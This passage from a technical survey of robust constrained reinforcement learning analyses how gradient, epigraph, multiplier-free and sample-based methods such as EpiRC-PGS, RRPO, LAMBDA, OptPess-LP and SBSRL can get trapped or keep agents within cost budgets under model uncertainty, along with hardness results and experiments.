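The paper minimises a loss, which is the same as maximising a return of the opposite sign. Its example has four states, two actions and two models, and an episode is equally likely to start in any state. The choice of action matters only in $s_1$ and $s_2$. The table compares two policies at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$ and leaves out the constant budget term.

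| Policy | Worst-case loss | Worst-case cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second action | 9.75 | 9.5 | 19.25 |
| Always the first action | 7.25 | 9.75 | 17 |

The first action is better overall because it lowers the loss by 2.5 and raises the cost by only 0.25. But an agent that always takes the second action can't discover this through small changes to its policy. If it switches to the first action only in $s_1$, it avoids a loss of 1 on that step and moves to $s_2$, where it still loses 1 per step. In the worst model for cost, the same change adds a cost of exactly 1, so the two effects cancel. Changing the action only in $s_2$ affects neither quantity.

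The improvement appears only when the agent changes its action in both states. It then alternates between the states and has a loss on every other step, while the extra cost remains 1. Policy gradient evaluates each change against the current policy, so it doesn't find this combination.

In this version the slope is zero at the bad policy. To make that policy a true trap, the proof changes some losses and costs by a small amount $\delta$ in favour of the second action. The printed proof sets $\delta = \gamma/4$, which gives a shortfall of only $\gamma H/16$. With $\delta = \gamma/12$ the same formula gives the stated $3\gamma H/16$, so the theorem still holds.

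Choosing a better multiplier doesn't remove the trap, since $\lambda = 1$ solves the dual problem for some budget. Strong duality wouldn't be enough to remove it either, because the agent would still have to maximise the Lagrangian over policies.

This weakens the guarantee for the robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues, who criticised RCPG's gradient in 2022. Their method updates the policy and $\lambda$ in turn, using separate worst cases for return and cost. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, meaning a policy where the slope is zero, but the bad policy above is also a stationary point. The two-model example therefore shows that convergence to a stationary point is not enough to establish that a policy is good. It doesn't show that their algorithm fails, because their proof covers only R-contamination sets and the example is not one of these. *Rectified Robust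 Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* adds that Wang and colleagues assume strong duality, but notes that a duality gap doesn't rule out success for every method of this kind.

### The epigraph form

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* tries to avoid the cancellation by never adding the two gradients. It sets a target $y$ for the worst-case return and treats the target as another constraint. In the notation used here, the agent minimises the larger of two violations:

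$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\Bigl\{\,y - \min_p J_p(\pi),\;\; \max_{p'} J_{c,p'}(\pi) - d\,\Bigr\}.$$

If the smallest possible $\Delta_y$ is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and the budget, so the agent can try a higher target. If the minimum is positive, the target is too high. The highest achievable target is the value of the robust constrained problem, and any policy that minimises $\Delta_y$ at that target is optimal. This is the epigraph form of the problem, which needs neither a multiplier nor strong duality.

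In version A of the crossing, the violations for a target $y$ are $y - 4x$ and $0.8x - 0.5$. With a target of 4, the best compromise is $x = 0.94$, which falls short of the target and exceeds the budget by 0.25 each. With a target of 2, $x = 0.52$ satisfies both with 0.08 to spare. With a target of 2.5, $x = 0.625$ satisfies both exactly.

The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, has an outer and an inner loop:

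1. Set the target to the middle of the range of possible returns.
2. Starting from any policy, find which of the two violations is larger, and take a gradient step to reduce that one alone. Repeat many times and keep the best policy found.
3. If that policy meets the target and the budget, discard the lower half of the range. Otherwise discard the upper half.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining range.

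With returns between 0 and 100, ten rounds narrow the target to within 0.1. Additional constraints add terms to the maximum. Unlike many Lagrangian methods, the algorithm doesn't need to average or store past policies.

The paper tested EpiRC-PGS on small random problems with five constraints, using ten random seeds in each of three settings. The uncertainty set contained five random models in the first setting and was a rectangular KL set in the second. The third had a single known model, which makes it an ordinary CMDP. In all three, EpiRC-PGS quickly found a low-loss policy that met the constraints. A Lagrangian method that adjusted one multiplier per constraint failed to find an acceptable policy in the KL setting, and averaging its policies failed to produce one in the five-model setting.

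EpiRC-PGS came close to the optimum in the ordinary CMDP, the only setting where the optimum was known, having been computed by linear programming. In the two robust settings, it did better than the Lagrangian method in the experiments, but the claim that its policies were near-optimal depended on the theory.

### The erratum and a smaller trap

The paper's convergence theory was wrong, and an erratum now withdraws two of its claims. Theorem 4 stated that every stationary point of $\Delta_y$ is optimal as long as an episode can start in any state. Corollary 1 concluded that EpiRC-PGS finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of policy evaluations that grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Theorem 5, the convergence result for the inner loop, relied on Theorem 4, so its proof fails too. The epigraph form and the search over targets are still correct,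 provided that another method solves the inner problem.

The error concerns policies at which two or more worst cases tie. Such a policy counts as stationary if some weighted average of the tied gradients offers no improvement. The proof assumed that one of the gradients must then offer no improvement on its own. The erratum's counterexample is the numbers −1 and 1, which both have size 1 but average to 0.

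*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows by example that optimisation can get stuck in the case the proof leaves open. The example has no constraint, only a loss to minimise against the worse of two models. It is essentially two rooms and a hazard, with a loss of 1 for every step spent in the hazard.

| Agent's choice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
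| First action, in either room | go to room 1 | go to room 2 |
| Second action in room 1 | go to the hazard | stay in room 1 |
| Second action in room 2 | stay in room 2 | go to the hazard |

An episode starts in each room with probability 0.45 and in the hazard with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that always takes the first action never enters the hazard after the start, so its loss is 0.1. An agent that always takes the second action enters the hazard from one of the rooms, and its loss is $0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.505$ in either model.

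Any small change to the "always second" policy makes the worst case worse. Suppose the agent takes the first action in room 1 with probability 0.01. In model 1, this slightly delays its entry into the hazard and lowers the loss by 0.0004. But in model 2, the agent would otherwise stay safely in room 1, so a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step raises the loss by about 0.07. Changing the action in room 2 has the same effect with the models reversed, and only a large change in both rooms improves the worst case.

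Following one gradient at a time does not solve this. A step along model 1's gradient makes the first action in room 1 more likely. Model 2 is then the worst case, and a step along its gradient reverses that change and makes the first action in room 2 more likely. The next step along model 1's gradient reverses this in turn. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, an agent that starts at "always second" never changes any action probability by more than three times the step size. The example also refutes a 2023 theorem by Wang, Ho and Petrik about unconstrained robust problems. The epigraph paper had tried to correct that theorem's proof.

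The same paper shows that either of two conditions restores the guarantee, again if an episode can start in any state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case model. The second is that, when several models tie for worst, one of them gives the highest expected loss for every action in every state. Rectangular sets satisfy the second condition when there is a single loss, so gradient descent can safely minimise worst-case cost alone or maximise worst-case return alone. The proven rate is slow, because the number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

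Minimising $\Delta_y$ is harder because the return target and the budget are often tied at the best policy, as they were in the crossing. If return and cost have different worst-case models, neither condition is guaranteed to hold. If one model is the only worst case for both under every policy, the first condition holds and gradient descent works. Optimisation is therefore easier when one model can bound both quantities.

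### How hard the problem is

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently avoid these traps on every problem. Kitamura and colleagues show this by proving that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy meets all the budgets in a robust constrained problem with rectangular dynamics.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each naming three variables and a desired value, true or false, for each one. The question is whether some assignment of values gives every clause at least one of its wishes. In the corresponding decision problem:

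1. The uncertain dynamics send the agent from the start to any one of the clauses.
2. The agent picks one of the three variables in that clause and moves to that variable's state, where it stays.
3. There it chooses true or false at every step.

Each clause has its own cost signal and constraint. The constraints have different worst-case models because each cost is highest when the dynamics send the agent to the matching clause. That cost stays within budget only if the agent makes one of the clause's literals true. The policy must behave the same way in a variable's state whichever clause led there, so meeting every constraint requires one assignment that satisfies all the clauses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the budget for each constraint is 8.18. If no such assignment exists, every policy exceeds at least one budget by 0.37 or more, so even an approximate answer would solve the satisfiability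 problem.

The construction needs one constraint per clause, and hard puzzles have many clauses. With a single constraint and rectangular dynamics, it is easy to decide whether a safe policy exists. The agent ignores the reward and uses robust dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. If that cost is over budget, no policy is safe.

With one budget, asking whether a safe policy can reach a given worst-case return is like asking whether a policy can meet two constraints. The 3-SAT proof doesn't settle how hard this is, because a puzzle with two clauses is trivial. The proof therefore leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists for finding the safe policy with the highest worst-case return when the agent has one hazard budget and rectangular dynamics.

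Similarly, Kitamura and colleagues show that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even without constraints, when the uncertainty set is a finite list of models. Their proof needs one model per clause, so it doesn't apply to a fixed list of three simulators, as in R3C. Gradient methods can still fail with only two models, as the two-room example shows.

The hardness result also depends on the agent having no memory. If the agent could remember which clause it came from, it could always make the choice that satisfies that clause, and a different choice after another clause. It would then meet every budget even if the puzzle had no solution. The result therefore applies to policies that depend only on the current state, which is the kind most of these algorithms search for.

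With rectangular dynamics, the agent can still quickly compute the lowest return and highest cost of any fixed policy. If an algorithm gets stuck at a suboptimal policy, the designer can therefore tell whether that policy is safe, but may not know that a better one exists.

### Methods without a multiplier

Because of the duality gap, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proposes RRPO, an algorithm that doesn't use a multiplier. RRPO adapts CRPO, a method for ordinary CMDPs that alternates between improving the return and repairing violated constraints. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) also alternate, reducing cost when the policy exceeds the budget and raising return otherwise.

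In version A of the crossing, a switching agent raises $x$ until the worst-case cost passes 0.5, then lowers $x$, so it stays close to the best value of 0.625. The duality gap does not affect this agent, which also finds the right compromise for the machine because it is never rewarded for being under budget.

The agent can still get trapped. Suppose that in the two-room example the cost is the loss, the return is minus the loss, and the budget is 0.505, so that "always second" exactly meets the budget. Any step that raises the worst-case return also lowers the worst-case cost, so switching between the two objectives makes no difference. An agent that takes small, plain gradient steps stays near a loss of 0.505, although a loss of 0.1 is available. The uncertainty set here isn't rectangular, so the example doesn't settle what happens with rectangular dynamics and one budget.

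The RRPO paper makes the stronger claim that, under suitable regularity conditions, the algorithm converges to a safe and approximately optimal policy and works with general uncertainty sets, given a way to compute the worst-case values. But Kitamura and colleagues list the problem RRPO addresses as an example of the setting they prove hard. Both results can hold only if RRPO's conditions exclude the hard cases, its tolerance is too wide to solve the puzzles, or it sometimes needs an enormous amount of computation.

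Limiting the size of the uncertainty set is one way to exclude the hard cases. In the 3-SAT construction, for example, the dynamics can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so the models are as far apart as they can be. When the set is small enough, RRPO's number of iterations matches the best known lower bound for ordinary CMDPs.

When the set of models is very small, a simpler approach also works. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a set in which every model is within 0.0001 of the estimated one in total variation. By the simulation bound, the return and cost of any policy differ from their values in the estimated model by at most about 1, on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent could lower its budget by 1, solve an ordinary CMDP in the estimated model, and meet the original budget in every model in the set. If a small change in the budget has little effect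 on the return, the agent would lose little return by ignoring the worst cases.

The RRPO experiments used a grid world and the mountain-car task, where an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. RRPO remained safe when the dynamics changed, while CRPO could break the constraint in the worst case. This result supports training against worst-case costs. But CRPO isn't a robust method, so the comparison doesn't show whether RRPO finds better policies than a robust method that uses a multiplier.

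## Posterior samples with optimistic return and pessimistic cost

Instead of searching for a worst-case model, an agent can draw a few models that fit its data and keep the most extreme prediction. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, do this in an algorithm called LAMBDA. Like R3C, it uses the highest cost among its models. But it also uses the highest return, to encourage exploration. The problem it tries to solve is

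$$\max_\pi\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal{P}} J_{c,p'}(\pi)\le d.$$

### How LAMBDA uses its samples

LAMBDA's world model is Bayesian. Instead of a single set of network weights, it has a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, which gives more probability to models that fit the data better. The exact posterior is out of reach for a large network, so LAMBDA fits a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through. Each update then works as follows:

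1. Draw five models from the posterior.
2. Simulate 15 steps in each model, with the same policy and the same starting state.
3. Estimate the return and the cost of each trajectory, using one critic for return and a separate critic for each cost to account for later steps.
4. Keep the largest return and, separately, the largest value of each cost.
5. Update the critics, the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$.

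Suppose the five models estimate the probability of a successful crossing as 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.76. As before, the true probability is 0.7 and the budget is 0.5.

| Version | Largest return (true: 7) | Model | Largest cost | Model | True cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: success costs 1 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.7 | rejected, rightly |
| B: failure costs 1 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.3 | passes, and is safe |

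In version A, the same model predicts both the highest return and the highest cost. In version B, these predictions come from different models, and the model with the highest return predicts a cost of 0.24, which is below the true cost. With a lower bound on return, the lowest return and the highest cost come from the same model in version B and from different models in version A.

The table uses each model's expected return and cost, but LAMBDA simulates only one trajectory per model. As with R3C's three simulators, the maximum therefore also depends on chance differences between trajectories. In LAMBDA, these differences raise both estimates further.

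### What a maximum over samples guarantees

Fix a policy, and suppose that the real dynamics behave like one more draw from the posterior. The true cost and the $N$ sampled costs are then $N+1$ draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The true cost is above all the samples with probability at most $1/(N+1)$, so

$$\Pr\Bigl(J_c^{\text{real}} \le \max_i J_{c,i}\Bigr) \ge \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

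With five samples this is 5/6. The result doesn't depend on model size or task length. A designer who wants 95 per cent coverage needs 19 samples.

The lowest return among the same samples would give a lower bound on return, again with probability at least 5/6, though LAMBDA doesn't compute it. Each bound fails with probability at most 1/6, so both hold with probability at least 2/3. In version A the probability is exactly 2/3, because the return bound fails when the true $p$ is below all the samples and the cost bound fails when it is above them. In version B both bounds fail only when the true $p$ is below all the samples, so they hold together with probability 5/6.

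These probabilities are averages over the possible true values. If the posterior is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8 and the true value is 0.7, the cost maximum in version A is valid 76 per cent of the time.

Repeated use also lowers the chance that every bound holds. Suppose the agent keeps the same policy and posterior for ten episodes but draws five new models before each one. The probability that the highest sampled cost is at least as high as the true cost in all ten episodes is 57 per cent, which is far too low for an agent that must be safe throughout training.

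### Why real coverage can be worse

The calculation assumes that the posterior is as wide as the real uncertainty. If the posterior for $p$ is normal and correctly centred on average but only half that wide, five samples cover the true cost 71 per cent of the time instead of 83. In version A, a return minimum and a cost maximum both hold only 42 per cent of the time instead of 67.

More samples can make up for a posterior that is too narrow, but not for one that gives a hazard zero probability. KL sets have the same weakness. As et al. assume that the real dynamics are among the plausible models, which a neural network can't guarantee. LAMBDA's samples also come from a distribution fitted to a single training run, so they may share the same errors.

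Optimisation causes a further problem, even with a perfect posterior. Suppose there are 100 routes, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being hazardous. For a route chosen in advance, the maximum over five samples misses a hazard only if the route is hazardous and all five samples show it as safe, which happens one time in 64. But an agent that searches for a route that looks safe in all five samples will find one 96 per cent of the time, and that route is still hazardous half the time. LAMBDA draws new models at every update, which makes any one set harder to exploit. A designer can make the original calculation valid again by checking the final policy against fresh samples drawn after training.

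### LAMBDA's results

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. LAMBDA received only images from the robot's viewpoint. The cost budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They compared LAMBDA with three model-free methods after one or two million steps, depending on the task. The table gives averages over the six tasks, scaled so that an unconstrained agent scores 1 on each measure.

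| Method | Return | Cost above budget after training | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

LAMBDA was the only method whose final policies met the budget on all six tasks, with average costs between 9 and 23. Its lead in return depends on the four-legged robot task, where it scored 5.4 and the other methods scored below zero. On the other five tasks its average return was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for constrained policy optimization, which exceeded the budget on every task. LAMBDA failed almost completely at pushing the box, because the box hid the goal from the camera. It learned the task when the box was partly transparent.

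LAMBDA exceeded the cost budget during training. On five of the six tasks, its cost averaged between 34 and 46 per 1,000 steps over all of training. As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open question.

An ablation tested the value of optimism and pessimism by replacing the two maxima with averages over five sampled models. The original version generally found safer policies with higher returns, and the averaging version failed to learn the button task. But the ablation changed the treatment of return and cost together, so it doesn't show how much optimism and pessimism each contributed. On three tasks, a version that ignored cost got no higher return than the full algorithm, so meeting the cost budget there did not reduce LAMBDA's return.

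### What overstated return does to the multiplier

The two maxima enter the same Lagrangian, so an agent that overstates return will accept more cost. In version B with the detour from earlier, the detour has a guaranteed return of 6 and no cost. If the true $p$ is 0.45, a crossing has a return of 4.5 and a cost of 0.55, so the detour has both the higher return and the lower cost. An agent that uses the extremes of the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 assigns a crossing a return of 8 and a cost of 0.6, so it prefers to cross whenever $\lambda$ is below 3.3.

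The multiplier settles at that value, with the agent crossing 83 per cent of the time. The real return is 4.75 and the real cost is 0.46, which is within budget, but the agent incurs this cost for reward that doesn't exist. The multiplier responds only to cost, so it doesn't correct this mistake. It rises enough to offset the imagined reward, and the cost stays within budget as long as the cost estimate is valid.

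With a pessimistic return of 4, the agent would have taken the detour, so an error in the cost estimate would have done no harm. When the return is optimistic, staying within the budget depends entirely on the cost estimate. Using the five samples above, the agent would estimate the cost of crossing at 0.48. The multiplier would then fall to zero, and the agent would cross every time, at a real cost of 0.55.

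These crossings do produce data, and failures lower the estimated return until the agent switches to the detour.

### Why the reward bonus has to grow

Pessimism about cost can stop this learning, even if the agent uses the highest plausible return. For example, suppose the true $p$ in version B is 0.7 and the detour is replaced with a well-known route that returns 6.8 at a cost of exactly 0.5. Crossing is better, with a return of 7 and a cost of 0.3. But at a pessimistic cost of 0.6, the agent may cross at most 83 per cent of the time, which gives an optimistic return of $0.83 \times 8 \approx 6.7$. The agent therefore always takes the known route and never gathers the data that would lower its cost estimate.

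Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, solve this by exaggerating the return further. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, applies to problems small enough to list every state. It adds a penalty $w$ to the estimated cost of each state and action, which shrinks as the agent gathers data, and a larger bonus to the reward:

$$\text{reward bonus} = \Bigl(1+\frac{4H}{d-c_0}\Bigr)\,w.$$

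Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, and $c_0$ is the cost of a safe policy that the agent knows from the start. The 1 covers ordinary error in the estimated return. The second term makes up for pessimism about cost, as the following steps show:

1. Let $U$ be the total penalty that the best safe policy collects in the estimated model. The model may overstate its cost by $U$, and the penalty adds another $U$, so its penalised cost can reach $d+2U$.
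2. Mix this policy with the known safe one, choosing the best policy with probability $x$. The agent runs the known policy alone until its penalised cost is below the midpoint of $c_0$ and $d$, so the mixture is within budget if $2Ux \le (1-x)(d-c_0)/2$.
3. At the largest such $x$, the ratio $(1-x)/x$ is $4U/(d-c_0)$. The mixture gives up a share $1-x$ of the best policy's return, which is at most $H$. An extra bonus of $4HU/(d-c_0)$ on the best policy makes up for this loss.

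Some permitted policy therefore always has an estimated return at least as high as the true return of the best safe policy. In the example, valuing a crossing at 9.6 would ensure this for every $p$ in the interval, although no plausible model values it above 8. LAMBDA adds no such bonus, so this proof does not apply to it.

OptPess-LP stays within budget in every episode with high probability, and its total shortfall in return grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Bura and colleagues prove the same for DOPE, with a bound on the shortfall that is smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of states. Because DOPE also plans with an optimistic model, it needs a smaller reward bonus. In one of their tests, $H$ is 10, the budget is 5 and the safe policy has a cost of 1. With these values, the reward bonus in OptPess-LP is 11 times the cost penalty. In DOPE it is 2.5 times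 the penalty for uncertain dynamics and 7.5 times the penalty for uncertain costs.

In that test, an agent streaming video had to keep a buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast connection. DOPE never exceeded the budget, while a method that used only optimism exceeded it significantly. OptPess-LP was also safe, but it relied on the known safe policy for so long that its shortfall grew in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE can use an optimistic model safely because its cost penalty is a correction term that covers every model in the set. LAMBDA has no such term, so its cost bound is valid only if one of its sampled models predicts a high enough cost.

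If the agent knows no safe policy, Liu and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, underestimates cost but adds a margin $\epsilon_k$ when it updates the multiplier after episode $k$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda + \hat J_c(\pi) + \epsilon_k - d\bigr).$$

The margin makes $\lambda$ rise faster and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. This keeps the total excess cost below a constant, however long training lasts. But episodes under budget offset those over it in this total, and the constant can be enormous. With the streaming test's numbers and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the margin takes about 48 billion episodes to fall to half the gap between the safe policy's cost and the budget.

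Optimism about the budget itself also gives up the stricter guarantee. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies agents that must learn the budget from data. If they assume the most generous plausible budget, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it may not be zero.

### Choosing safe plans before rewarding ones

An agent can also avoid trading cost for imagined reward by doing without a multiplier, as CAP does. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), Liu, Zhou and colleagues train an ensemble of four or five networks and plan eight steps ahead. Their planner, like CAP's, discards unsafe action sequences and ranks the rest by reward, or ranks them all by cost if none is safe. It draws 500 sequences at a time and bases the next 500 on the best 12.

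The reward of a sequence is its average over the networks, while its cost uses the worst network at every step:

$$\hat C = \sum_t \beta^t \max_b\, c\bigl(s^{b}_{t+1}\bigr),$$

where $s^b_{t+1}$ is the next state that network $b$ predicts and $\beta$ is a discount factor. This is at least as cautious as taking the worst network for the whole sequence. If two networks each predict one collision, but at different steps, the sum counts both. With a budget of zero the two rules agree, since either one rejects a sequence if any network predicts a collision.

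The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The two alternatives used the same networks but subtracted a large fixed penalty from the reward for each violation.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
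| Car robot, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust method earned slightly less reward. The comparison supports discarding unsafe plans before ranking the rest by reward, but doesn't separately test the worst-network rule. The calculation may overstate coverage for this ensemble, because the networks share most of their training data. As et al. tried this kind of planner with LAMBDA's world model, and it did considerably worse than LAMBDA. They attribute this to the planner's short horizon, since it has no critics to estimate what happens later.

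### A guarantee when the truth is not a random draw

The 5/6 figure treats the real dynamics as random, but the agent faces one fixed environment. Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee for that case in their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL). They draw $M$ possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They assume that the real dynamics differ from the process's mean by a function of limited complexity, with a known bound $B$. At least one sample is then within $\zeta$ of the real dynamics everywhere, with probability $1-\delta$, if

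$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\bigl(1-e^{-m(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\bigr)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of state coordinates, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the process, with its mean subtracted, stays within $\zeta$ of zero.

The agent then lowers the budget enough to cover an error of $\zeta$ and requires each policy's predicted cost to stay within the lower budget under every sample. As a result, its policies are safe in all episodes with probability at least $1-2\delta$, provided it starts with a policy that is safe under all the initially plausible dynamics. Searching for policies that look safe in the samples doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the close sample predicts the cost of every policy accurately.

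With $B = 2$, $\phi(\zeta) = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the required number of samples is about 66,000 for two state coordinates and nearly 5 quadrillion for seven.

SBSRL evaluates return in the mean model, so its return estimate is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. To make the agent explore, it adds a constraint that each policy must visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this constraint. Vignola and colleagues prove that, under further smoothness assumptions, this happens after finitely many episodes and the final policy is nearly as good as any the agent could have reached safely.

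The experiments used far fewer samples than the theorem requires. With 30 samples, SBSRL swung up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding the budget, while an agent that checked cost only in the mean model exceeded it on both tasks. These experiments also drew a new random error at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover, instead of following one sampled function throughout. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theorem also had no violations and earned similar returns.

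Vignola and colleagues also tested a version that uses five neural networks on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. They first trained it on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the car improved on that policy and stayed within budget, while a version that used the average cost prediction incurred higher costs. The theorem doesn't apply to the neural-network version.
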